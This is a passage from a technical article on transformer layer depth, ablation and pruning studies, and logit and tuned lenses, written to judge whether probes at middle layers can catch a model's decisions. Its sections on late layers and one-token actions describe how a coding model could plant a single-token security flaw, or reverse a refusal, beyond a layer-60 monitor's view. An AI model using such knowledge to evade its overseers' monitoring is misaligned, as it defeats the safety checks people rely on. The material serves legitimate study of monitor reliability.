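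The model can get around this limit only by writing a token, which goes back in at the bottom so that all 80 layers can build on it. Theory suggests that this makes a great difference. Kolaitis and Sengupta survey results showing that, without written intermediate steps, transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only the problems that fixed-depth circuits can. Under idealised assumptions about attention, a transformer that writes enough intermediate steps can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Complexity theorists believe that this makes many more problems solvable, though nobody has proved it. These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't establish what 20 layers can do with a particular prompt.

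Counting layers is also a rough measure, since one layer contains many operations. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count elementary steps instead, such as adding two numbers. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the longest chain of such steps between one human-readable token and the next. For standard transformers, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

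depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where d is the length of the residual-stream vector, S is the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a machine can add numbers in pairs, all at the same time, so that summing 8,192 numbers takes 13 rounds. With vectors of that length and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 86 steps. The layers above a monitor at layer 22 then allow about 5,000 steps in a row, and those above layer 60 about 1,700. A text one-sixteenth as long would reduce both figures by only about 5%.

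These figures are upper limits, and trained models may fall far short of them. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) give a better idea of what a model does with its remaining layers. They studied Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, on sums such as 42 + 20 + 15. For the first 15 layers, they replaced the vector at each position with an average over many sums that had the same token there, so that no vector carried information about the numbers at other positions. They then let the last position attend to the others in the next two layers only. This restricted model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model solved.

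So 17 layers were enough to bring three numbers together, add them and produce the answer. A larger model may not need the same number of layers for the same sum, but the result suggests that the 20 layers above a monitor at layer 60 are enough for a small calculation. Moving the monitor from layer 22 to layer 60 cuts the number of layers above it by about two-thirds. The remaining layers could compare two facts or compute a short sum, but probably couldn't work out a long plan.

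The limit also depends on the architecture. In a looped transformer, the chain grows with the number of loops. The blog post *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument* (MBaert, 2026) describes a variant in which it would also grow with the length of the text. Transformers store data about each token for later tokens to attend to, and some looped designs save memory by letting later loops overwrite what earlier loops stored. If loop 6 overwrites the data from loop 1, loop 1 at the next token reads a result from loop 6, and every further token can extend the chain.

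OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-6 Astra works this way. In MBaert's tests of long calculations without written steps, Astra managed roughly three times as many steps as OpenAI's other models. Yet OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra may make better use of a similar depth, but outsiders can't work out the limit by counting layers when a model's architecture is undisclosed.

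### Reading only the last position

The formula for the logits uses the layer-22 vectors at every position, but many probes read only the vector at the last position. Such a probe can miss a fact that the model has represented since the first layer if attention hasn't yet moved it to the last position.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, measured when this happens for names. They gave Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, prompts that mention a friend called Einstein and then ask for the friend's name. They let only a few consecutive layers read the name and checked whether the model could still answer. It never could when those layers were in the first half. Most of the copying happened in two groups of layers in the second half, one around layer 20 and the other at the very end. A probe on the last position at layer 18 would therefore probably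 not find "Einstein", although one on the name's own position would find it easily. In theory, the name leaves some trace in the last position's vector by then, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved, but hardly any of it is likely to be usable.

Other facts reach the last position earlier. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) asked 32-layer models for the capital of Italy and replaced the vector for "Italy" with one for "France". The answer changed to "Paris" when they made the swap up to about two-thirds of the way through the model. Later swaps had no effect, which suggests that the last position already contained the necessary information.

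In their arithmetic tests, however, skipping attention in the upper layers of a maths model reduced its accuracy to chance, and they suggest that such problems need attention throughout the network. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that two layers were enough for Llama-3-8B. One possible reason is that skipping attention altogether also stops the model from attending to the first token of the text. Mamidanna and colleagues always allowed this, because they had found that removing it ruined the model's performance.

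A monitor that reads every position must also combine what it reads. The simplest Gemini probe only averages linear scores, so its output is still linear. If the user's employer appears at one position and the document's owner at another, such a probe could detect both facts but be unable to determine whether they match. The model's own attention and MLP blocks combine these facts in later layers.

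### One token or many

A late decision is also easier to hide when it takes fewer tokens to carry out. Suppose a coding model plants a security flaw by writing "less than or equal to" where the program needs "less than". This may take only one token. Layers 61 to 80 could choose that token in one forward pass, and a monitor at layer 60 could not detect the choice until the flaw was in the code.

A flaw that takes 40 lines of code is harder to hide. Each token the model writes goes back through the monitored layer, so the lower layers soon process a half-finished backdoor and may represent it as a backdoor. Late layers could in principle maintain the plan above the monitored layer, because layers 71 to 80 can use layer 70's output at earlier tokens. But, as with the deception about a failed test, it would be easier to form the plan in lower layers and reuse it.

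Repetition also helps the monitor. If the monitor had a 5% chance of detecting the plan at each token, and these chances were independent, it would have a 92% chance of detecting the plan within 50 tokens. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a probe that fails to detect the plan at one token will probably fail at the next for the same reason. The calculation also assumes that the monitor keeps running while the model writes.

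There is some direct evidence that models represent properties of a whole reply by mid-depth. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained linear probes to estimate how many tokens remained in Qwen3-4B's answers to school maths problems. Most of the drop in error came in the middle third of the network, and the error levelled off at about 80 tokens in the upper third. This evidence comes from one small model, and length is a much more ordinary property than an intention to deceive. The probes might also be picking up how hard the question is, which would predict the length even if the model had no plan for it.

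### Readable and used

A property can be readable at a layer without influencing what the model does. In a control experiment in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a tiny looped transformer on a task in which the input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes for the task scored a perfect 1.0 at every loop, but so did probes on the input embeddings alone, before the model had computed anything. The probes' success was therefore no evidence of reasoning, because the information was already in the prompt.

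Late layers don't necessarily discard information that is readable in the activations but doesn't reach the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a list of names, each paired with a task, and later asked for one name's task. When OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B answered wrongly, a probe on its activations still identified the right task 73% of the time.

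Their counterexample shows why this doesn't prove that the model lost the answer as it passed through the layers. In a yes-or-no version, suppose the logit for "No" is always 0, while the logit for "Yes" is −1 when "Yes" is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always answers "No" because "Yes" scores lower even when it is correct. But the right answer can still be read from the logits, so the information has survived every layer.

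Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether Pythia-1.4B loses information about the answer in its final step, from the last vector to the logits. On 193 questions that the fully trained model had got wrong, a probe on the last vector did not do detectably better than one on the logits. They had only 20 training examples for each possible answer, so they could have missed a small loss.

Changing the activations gives better, though not conclusive, evidence of use. When the researchers pushed the model's state towards the answer the probe had found, they corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a push in a random direction. The later layers can clearly respond to that direction. However, the push was half as long as the state vector, and a model may respond to such a large change even along a direction it hardly uses on its own.

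Whether a model uses a piece of information also depends on position and depth. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, asked three models questions such as which month comes four months after March. Altering the vector for the starting month changed the answer mainly when done in the first two-thirds of the layers. In the last third, altering the vector at the final token had most of the effect. "March" is probably still readable at its position near the top of the model, but the answer no longer depends much on it there. If a late layer changed the answer, a probe at the position of "March" would not detect the change.

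A monitor can use any signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour, even one that doesn't drive it, and a fact about the prompt is often enough. But that correlation may fail on an unfamiliar kind of prompt or after further training, and the probe's output could then stay the same while the model's behaviour changes. A signal that the model relies on to produce the behaviour is safer, because the behaviour is less likely to change unless the signal does too.

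## What happens when late layers are removed

If late layers only put a finished decision into words, removing them should leave most of a model's decisions unchanged. Researchers have removed layers in many experiments, usually to make models smaller and cheaper to run. Results from 2024 suggested that some models could lose nearly half their layers, mostly late ones, and still answer questions almost as well as before. Measurements from 2026 suggest that models depend on their late layers much more than those results implied.

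### Ways of removing a layer

The simplest method, layer ablation, skips one layer and runs the rest of the model unchanged. If a researcher skips layer 70 of 80, layer 71 receives h₆₉ instead of h₇₀, so it writes something slightly different, and so do the layers after it. With F̃ for what a layer writes in the altered run, the last vector changes by

h₈₀ − h̃₈₀ = F₇₀ + (F₇₁ − F̃₇₁) + … + (F₈₀ − F̃₈₀)

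The experiment therefore measures both what layer 70 wrote and how the ten layers above it react when that is missing.

Swapping two neighbouring layers keeps both but reverses their order, so that layer 71, for example, runs before layer 70. If the output hardly changes, neither layer depends much on the other's result. Deleting a block removes many consecutive layers. Researchers often then retrain the model briefly, which they call healing, so that the remaining layers can adapt. Experiments with healing test whether a smaller model can learn to do the same job. Experiments without it are more relevant to a safety monitor, because the monitor has to work on the original model.

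The usual score is perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty per token, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as one choosing evenly among ten tokens. Some studies also count how often the top token stays the same, or test the altered model on exam questions.

### Skipping and swapping single layers

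Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, they skipped each layer in turn, then swapped each pair of adjacent layers, and compared the predictions with those of the intact model.

Away from the two ends of the stack, skipping a layer or swapping it with its neighbour left the models' top token unchanged 72% to 95% of the time, without retraining. Skipping generally did more harm than swapping, so what a middle layer computes seems to matter more than exactly when it runs.

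Even with 95% agreement, the altered model's long replies can still diverge from the original's. If each token had an independent 5% chance of changing, the wording would differ within 20 tokens about 64% of the time. Most of these changes would be harmless rewordings, but the score counts a changed decision the same way.

Skipping or moving the first layer made every model's predictions nearly uniform across the vocabulary, probably because each later layer then received input very different from the input it was trained on. Interfering with the last layer also generally caused benchmark performance to collapse. Swapping the last two layers flattened the predictions of some models in the same way, but left those of the GPT-2 models mostly unchanged.

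The damage from removing the last layer shows that a model needs that layer to produce sensible output, but not that the layer chooses the output. When a model spreads its probability over thousands of tokens, its output is no longer grammatical and no longer reflects a decision, so the experiment can't show where the decision came from.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements and proposed that models process text in four stages.

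| Stage | Rough position | What the layers seem to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Join tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Work out meaning in context | Probes for word meaning improve, while the logit lens is still undecided |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn meaning into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons appear and the lens approaches the final output |
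| Residual sharpening | About the last 10% | Remove leftovers and unlikely tokens | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

For the second stage, probes were trained to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Their accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where the logit lens still showed no clear next token, and then declined.

The evidence for the last two stages comes mostly from counting neurons. Prediction neurons become more common from the middle layers onwards and peak about 85% of the way through the model. Suppression neurons then outnumber them and are most concentrated in the final few layers. The strongest Phi models had the highest densities, with suppression neurons making up as much as 25% or so of a layer. The MLP blocks also write larger vectors towards the end of the model.

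To test whether late layers sharpen predictions, Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of the model made the final predictions more confident, and repeating layers at around 80% to 90% of depth also improved some benchmark scores. Suppression can produce both this increase in confidence and the drop in confidence in the right answer found at GPT-2's last layer, because lowering the scores of unlikely tokens sharpens a prediction, while lowering the leading token's score flattens it.

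Suppression neurons may do more than clean up noise. In one experiment, researchers trained probes on 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and did about as well as the model itself. These neurons therefore respond to fairly specific information about the next token.

The four stages fit the finishing view well for ordinary text. They don't exclude a late reversal, because a neuron that lowered the score of "Sorry" on a few unusual prompts would count as another suppression neuron. Lad and colleagues warn that the stages describe averages, that several can overlap in one layer, and that individual tokens may take different paths.

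### Cutting out half the model

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known case for treating deep layers as dispensable. The researchers deleted blocks from models with 32 to 80 layers, choosing the block with the smallest angle between the residual-stream vectors entering and leaving it. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary web text to repair the damage, a step called healing.

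Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped suddenly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after 45% to 55% of the layers were removed in Llama-2 models, about 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and only 20% in the Qwen models of the time.

The blocks that changed the vector least were usually deep in the model but did not include the final layer, which changed it a great deal. Gromov and colleagues concluded that the final layer should never be dropped. They also tried a simpler recipe that removes layers from the second-to-last downwards. Removing half of an 80-layer model this way leaves layers 1 to 39 and layer 80, so 19 of the 20 late layers are gone. After healing, Llama-2-70B did about as well on MMLU with this recipe as with the more careful one.

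Before healing, however, accuracy under the simple recipe fell quickly towards chance, and the loss on web text rose sharply after even a few deletions. The intact model was therefore using those layers, although brief retraining could compensate for their removal.

Any amount of pruning lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene. Accuracy on MMLU held up even when the model wrote out its reasoning first, so long answers alone do not explain the lower scores. The researchers suggest that shallow layers store knowledge and deeper ones are needed for reasoning. Two benchmarks are limited evidence for that claim, and HellaSwag is only loosely a test of reasoning. The tests also did not cover whether a pruned model still refuses harmful requests or tells the truth.

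*ShortGPT* (2024) uses a similar way of finding removable layers. It scores each layer by its Block Influence:

BI = 1 − average cosine similarity between the layer's input and output

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A layer's score falls as the similarity between its input and output rises, so a layer that barely changes the direction of the residual stream scores close to 0. These scores correlated with the rise in perplexity after removing each layer.

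But a small change in the stream's direction can still affect the output. Suppose a layer adds a vector at right angles to the stream and a tenth as long. The layer's BI is only about 0.005. The vector could reverse a close decision if it lies along the direction that separates "Yes" from "No", though in another direction it may do nothing.

The method also does poorly on newer models. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) used it to remove 7 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers without healing. Average perplexity over three sets of text rose from 14 to 263. Their own method removed the same number of layers but chose different ones, and perplexity rose only to 28.

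Healing makes the 2024 results harder to interpret. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that, after healing, models that had lost a random quarter of their layers did about as well as models that had lost a carefully chosen quarter. The choice mattered only with heavier pruning. When half the layers were removed, the best method kept 42% of normalised performance and random removal kept about 21%. So when a healed model performs well without its late layers, this may be due more to the retraining than to anything particular about late layers, since removing other layers might have done no more harm.

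### Costs that rise with depth

Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, skipped one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, without healing. Both models have 80 layers and have been through post-training, so they are closer to the models that people actually use than most of those in the earlier studies. For each layer, the researchers computed

cost of layer i = perplexity without layer i − perplexity of the full model

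The first few layers were essential, and perplexity exceeded 10,000 when the most critical one was removed. Beyond those, removing a layer did more damage the deeper it was, in both models. Chen and Wei conclude that the shallower layers are more redundant, which is almost the opposite of how Gromov and colleagues are usually read.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Gromov and colleagues mostly measured healed models on multiple-choice questions, while Chen and Wei measured unhealed models on web text. Gromov and colleagues also found that deleting deep layers hurt performance considerably when they used their simple recipe without healing, the condition closest to Chen and Wei's. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that late layers substantially affected the current prediction, although they had little effect on later tokens.

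Perplexity also depends on the model's confidence, so a rise in perplexity doesn't mean that late layers determine more of the model's choices. In the earlier "Yes" or "No" example, halving a correct lead of 2.5 raised the penalty from 0.08 to 0.25. If removing a layer did this at every token, perplexity would rise by about 19%, but the model would still rank the same tokens first. The last layers adjust confidence on ordinary text, so deleting them should raise perplexity substantially even if they never change an answer.

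### Redundancy depends on the test

In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) shows that two reasonable tests can easily disagree about which layers a model can spare. A replacement test copies one layer's weights over another's, so that one layer runs twice and the other not at all. An interchange test swaps the positions of two layers, so that both still run. In either test, a pair looks redundant if the predictions change only slightly. Garcia used each test to choose three layers, deleted them without healing and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Layer numbers start at 0.

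| Model | Test that chose the layers | Layers deleted | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | Interchange | 15, 17, 20 | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | Replacement | 28, 31, 32 | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Interchange | 24, 25, 26 | 40.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Replacement | 9, 10, 11 | 39.1% |

In Qwen, the replacement test picked three layers in the last quarter, and removing them did almost five times as much damage as removing three middle layers. In Llama, the interchange test, not the replacement test, picked late layers, and removing them did about as much damage as removing the three much earlier ones. Removing three randomly chosen middle layers from Llama degraded performance by 40.4%. A general claim that late layers are dispensable, or that they are essential, would therefore be wrong for at least one of these models.

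The damage from removing a layer doesn't always rise steadily with depth either. In Qwen3-8B, removing layer 6 alone raised perplexity by 73.9%, compared with 2.5% for layer 17 and 11.2% for layer 32. Garcia also followed Pythia models through training and found that the gap between the two tests grew, so how replaceable a layer looks depends partly on how long the model has trained.

The choice of which layers to remove also depends on the scoring method. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed seven or nine layers from three models with about 8 billion parameters each. They chose the layers whose removal did least harm, measured in one condition by perplexity on web text and in the other by the model's preference for correct answers on commonsense questions. They mostly selected consecutive middle-to-late layers when using perplexity, but layers scattered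 through the stack when using the questions.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a layer is redundant only for a given purpose, and only while particular other layers remain. This would explain how the 2024 and 2026 studies could all report accurate measurements and still differ on which layers a model needs.

The researchers changed both the text and the scoring rule between their two conditions, so they can't tell which caused the difference. One of Garcia's checks suggests it was mainly the scoring rule. When he measured perplexity on film reviews instead of Wikipedia, the ranking of the removals by their effect on perplexity hardly changed. But film reviews and Wikipedia are both ordinary prose, and prompts that ask for something dangerous might produce a different ranking.

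The position also has limits, because nearly every study finds the first layer indispensable and most treat the last one as special too. Yun and colleagues, for instance, never let their method remove either. They also found stable differences between model families. In Qwen models, vectors at different depths resembled each other throughout the stack, while in Llama models the resemblance was mostly between nearby layers. These patterns are real properties of the models, but they don't give each layer a fixed importance, since, as Yun and colleagues point out, two layers can do different things with similar input vectors.

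### Self-repair

Removing a layer can also have little effect even when that layer contributes a great deal to the output, because later layers may compensate for its absence. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect in 2023, and Rushing and Nanda explored it further in 2024 under its more common name, self-repair. In the formula for skipping layer 70, self-repair means that the changes in layers 71 to 80 cancel part of the loss of F₇₀.

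A late layer can compensate for the removal of an earlier one without a special backup system. Suppose that most of a model's layers together put "Yes" ahead of "No" by 2.0, and layer 60 adds another 3.0. Layer 70 contains a suppression neuron that subtracts 2.0 whenever the lead is above 4.0. In the normal run, the lead reaches 5.0 and the neuron cuts it to 3.0. Without layer 60, the lead is only 2.0 and the neuron doesn't activate. Removing layer 60 therefore lowers the final lead by only 1.0, although the layer normally contributes 3.0, so ablation understates its contribution by two-thirds.

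The final normalisation can have a similar effect. If removing a layer makes σ 10% smaller, the other layers' contributions to the normalised output grow by about 11%.

Some of this cancelling happens in intact models too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven major open models. If layer 71 normally cancels part of what layer 70 writes, skipping layer 70 does less damage than its output would suggest. Since many layers routinely counteract their neighbours, a late layer that opposes the one before it is not necessarily reversing a decision.

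Self-repair may partly explain why Chen and Wei measured a larger rise in perplexity when they skipped later layers. Sixty layers could compensate for skipping layer 20, but only two could compensate for skipping layer 78, and only the normalisation follows the last layer. Late layers could therefore look more important because fewer layers remain to compensate for their removal. However, an error at layer 20 passes through many more layers and can grow on the way, which would have the opposite effect. The perplexity figures alone can't separate the two effects.

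Removing several layers at once can remove both a layer and the layers that would have compensated for it. Garcia found that skipping layers 5, 13 and 15 of GPT-2 Medium one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%. Skipping all three together raised it by 22.3%, more than the 17% sum of the separate increases. This is consistent with self-repair, but it could also happen because each deletion makes the later layers' inputs less like those they received in training.

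That second possibility means ablation can also exaggerate a layer's role. Deleting a layer may change a decision because later layers handle the unfamiliar input poorly, even if the deleted layer normally plays no part in that decision. Ablation shows how the rest of the model behaves without a layer, which can understate or overstate what the layer does when it is present.

### What perplexity can miss

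If removing a layer raises perplexity only slightly, the layer matters little for predicting text like the test text, at least while the other layers are in place. But the small rise provides almost no evidence about rare behaviour. Suppose layer 75 reverses a refusal on one prompt in 10,000 by changing the first token of the reply, and each prompt and reply together contain 1,000 tokens. Removing the layer would then restore the refusal by changing one token in 10 million. If the penalty on that token changed by 5, the average penalty would change by 0.0000005. The smallest increase in the average from deleting a layer in Qwen3-8B, layer 17, was about 0.025, roughly 50,000 times as large.

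The actual tests are even less likely to detect such a layer. They mostly use web pages and Wikipedia articles, which contain few requests that a model would refuse, so the layer might never do anything unusual during the test.

Averages can hide large effects even in small samples of ordinary text. Garcia replaced layers with one another in GPT-2 Medium and measured how far the predictions moved on 100 prompts, on a scale where 0 means no change. Layers 4 and 6 were one of the most interchangeable pairs in the model by average change, at 0.042, but the change on the worst prompt was 1.00.

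Perplexity can also stay almost steady while a model's answers become much less accurate. Gromov and colleagues removed more and more layers from Llama-2-70B, healing it each time. Its accuracy on MMLU fell sharply to chance once somewhere between 40% and 50% of the layers were gone, but its loss on web text rose slowly and smoothly throughout.

The reverse happened when Kim and colleagues removed nine layers from Qwen3-8B in two different ways. One version had an average perplexity of 32 and answered 54.7% of commonsense questions correctly. The other had a perplexity of about 54,000, so it could barely predict ordinary text, yet it answered 53.3% correctly. Guessing would score roughly 38%. The questions only required ranking a few given answers, which the second version could still do after losing most of its ability to write.

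To find out whether late layers change a particular decision, researchers have to measure that decision. For refusals, they would need harmful and harmless prompts for which they know how the intact model behaves. They would then remove late layers and count how many refusals become compliance and how many compliant replies become refusals. They would need to count nonsense replies separately, because a model that can no longer write a sentence has neither refused nor complied.

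## When predictions settle, and what stopping early changes

Deleting a layer disturbs every layer above it, so a changed answer may only reflect the disturbance. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the model intact and using a lens to decode its top token at each layer. If that token changes between layer 60 and layer 80, either the layers in between changed the model's prediction or the lens decoded layer 60 incorrectly.

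Both views of late layers allow the leading token to change late. On the finishing view, these changes should be choices of wording, while on the opposing view some of them should reverse a decision. Counting late changes therefore can't decide between the views unless the count separates changes of wording from reversed decisions.

### Early exit and settling depth

Early exit means taking the prediction from an intermediate layer and not running the layers above it. Engineers use it to save computation on easy tokens. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, describe the usual rule. After each layer, the model computes a confidence score between 0 and 1, such as the gap between the probabilities of its two leading tokens. It stops at the first layer where

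confidence ≥ λ

where λ is a threshold that the developer chooses. If no layer reaches the threshold, the model runs to the end. Stopping early also leaves a gap for later tokens, whose upper layers expect to attend to vectors that the skipped layers never produced. Schuster and colleagues filled it by copying the last computed vector upwards.

In a test of the best possible saving, an 8-layer T5 model stopped at the first layer that agreed with the full model's choice, which the stopping rule knew in advance. It used 1.53 layers per token on average, and its news summaries scored 38.24 on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries, compared with 38.32 for the full model. This case is unusually favourable because T5 reads the article with a separate stack of layers, which always ran in full, and because training rewarded every layer, not only the last, for predicting the next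 token.

Settling depth describes the same process in a model that runs all its layers. In its strict form, it is the earliest layer from which the leading token stays the same as the model's final choice. Suppose the lens shows "Paris" at layer 50, "France" at layer 51 and "Paris" from layer 52 onwards. The token settles at layer 52, although stopping at layer 50 would have produced the same word.

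### Changed words and changed decisions

Schuster and colleagues point out that "the concert was wonderful and long" and "the concert was long and wonderful" differ from the first adjective onwards but mean the same thing. If the prediction switched from "wonderful" to "long" in a late layer, it would count as a changed token even if the meaning of the full sentence stayed the same.

Suppose an 80-layer model screens payments, and its next token will be "Approve", "Accept", "Reject" or "Decline". The table shows invented probabilities at layer 60 and three possible results at layer 80.

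| | Approve | Accept | Reject | Decline | Leading token | Total for paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.08 | Approve | 0.80 |
| Layer 80, reworded | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.08 | Accept | 0.80 |
| Layer 80, reversed | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.20 | Reject | 0.35 |
| Layer 80, same word | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 | Approve | 0.45 |

A monitor that read "will pay" at layer 60 would be right in the reworded case and wrong in the reversed one, but the top token settles late in both. In the last row, "Approve" remains the most likely token, so the top token may have settled much earlier, but a system that samples its output will now block the payment more often than not. Settling depth can therefore show a late change when the decision is the same and miss a shift in the decision. The total in the last column avoids both errors because it adds up the probabilities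 of all the tokens that carry out the same decision.

Researchers can compute such totals when a task has a fixed set of answers. In ordinary text, a reply that begins with "The" could continue in almost any way, so they have to let the model keep writing. Schuster and colleagues did this by replacing one token of a summary with the first layer's choice and letting the full model write the rest. This changed the summary much less than inserting the full model's tenth-ranked token, mainly because the first layer's choice was usually accurate. Replacements near the start did the most damage. But the researchers scored how similar the texts were, and that score can stay high even when a single "not" reverses the meaning.

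### The tuned lens

Any measurement of settling depth relies on a lens, and the plain logit lens tends to show predictions later than the model forms them. This lens skips the remaining layers, and Belrose and colleagues give two reasons why that misleads. First, if those layers add much the same vector to every input, leaving it out gives the unembedding something unlike its usual input. Second, the format in which layers store information shifts gradually from layer to layer and often changes sharply at the last one.

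Both problems bias the lens toward some tokens and against others. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared differed by only 0.0068 bits. If the lens underrates a token until the format changes, the token seems to be chosen late even when the model had the information to choose it much earlier.

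The tuned lens corrects the vector before unembedding it:

TunedLens(h₆₀) = LogitLens(A₆₀h₆₀ + b₆₀)

The matrix A₆₀ translates layer 60's format into that of the last layer, and the vector b₆₀ stands in for what the remaining layers add on average. Each layer has its own pair. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts A and b to minimise the average of

KL = Σ p_final(v) · ln( p_final(v) / p_lens(v) )

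where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the lens and the model give identical probabilities. The target is the model's own output, not the correct next word, so the lens has no incentive to learn facts that the model doesn't know.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses on about 200,000 tokens in a 12-layer model. After the ninth layer, the plain lens's top token was right 22.7% of the time and the tuned lens's 29.7%. The gap was 6 to 8 percentage points at nearly every layer up to the ninth, and disappeared at the last layer. So the tuned lens showed predictions forming somewhat earlier, but accuracy still rose fastest near the end. In one example, "moon" overtook "planet" only in the eleventh layer.

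The tuned lens can make the opposite mistake and hide a late change. It is trained to predict the final output, so it can learn to make some of the changes that later layers make. If layer 75 nearly always changed "Approve" to "Accept", the best translation for layer 60 would already show "Accept". But a reversal on only one prompt in 10,000 would hardly affect the training, so it would still appear as a late change.

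The plain lens also remains better for some purposes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both lenses to predict the layer of Gemma-2-2B where adding a vector to the residual stream would change the answer most. The plain lens identified the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five kinds of question, while the tuned lens did so only for geography. The tuned lens is better at showing when information becomes available, but that information may not yet be in a form that acts directly on the output, which the plain lens is better at detecting.

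### Early guesses and later answers

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) used the tuned lens to follow predictions through the layers of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. At Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common in English Wikipedia, such as "the" or "of", compared with only about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of the early predictions of these common tokens changed by the last layer, as did nearly all early predictions of rarer tokens.

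Most of these changes, such as "Paris" replacing "the", produce a first answer rather than reverse an earlier one. With little information from the context, a layer's best prediction is a common word. Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the lens itself was producing the common words. They retrained it with a thousand times fewer updates for the most frequent token, and that token still dominated the early layers.

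The layer at which a model's final output token first became its top prediction depended on the type of token. In Pythia and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, this happened at about layer 5 on average for words such as "the" and "a", and at around layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For one-token factual answers, it happened at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama3-8B. When the answer took several tokens, the first became the top prediction only at around layer 25 in both models. For three-token answers in Pythia, such as "New York City", the average layers for the first, second and third tokens were 27, 20 and 12.

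Layer 27 of 32 is in the last quarter of the network, and the first token of a place name largely determines which place the model names. This looks more like a late choice of answer than a late choice of wording. But the lens is applied only at the position where the answer will appear. A probe at every position might find the fact earlier, as at the token "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower example.

Tasks with a fixed set of answers give clearer evidence. Gupta and colleagues tested multiple-choice exam questions, film-review sentiment and two other such tasks. The valid answers rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the network, and the model chose between them in the second half. On exam questions, Pythia's top-ranked option kept changing across the layers, with some preference for A in the middle ones. On film reviews, "positive" ranked ahead of "negative" on average until the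 last layer.

To confirm the two phases, the researchers copied a vector from a film-review prompt into an exam question at the same layer. The model still answered with A, B, C or D when they did this early in the network, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it later. This shows when the model fixes the set of possible answers, but not when it picks one. The rankings give some evidence about when it picks, but they are averages over many questions, so they can't show how many individual answers the last layer reversed. Pythia is also a fairly old base model, and stronger models may choose earlier.

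### How many tokens settle late

If difficult tokens settle later, an answer with many late-settling tokens might reflect more careful work. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, tested this idea in reasoning models. They compared the plain lens's probabilities at each layer, p_ℓ, with the final ones, p_L, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D_ℓ = H((p_L + p_ℓ)/2) − ½H(p_L) − ½H(p_ℓ)

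H is the entropy of a prediction. The divergence is zero when two predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. A token settles at the first layer where D_ℓ is 0.5 or less. If that layer is at least 85% of the way through the model, the token is a deep-thinking token.

In an answer from gpt-oss-120B, which has 36 layers, words such as "and" and "is" settled early. Tokens after "+" or "=" settled late, and so did the answers "13" and "(D)". The answer "13" settled earlier when the model repeated it.

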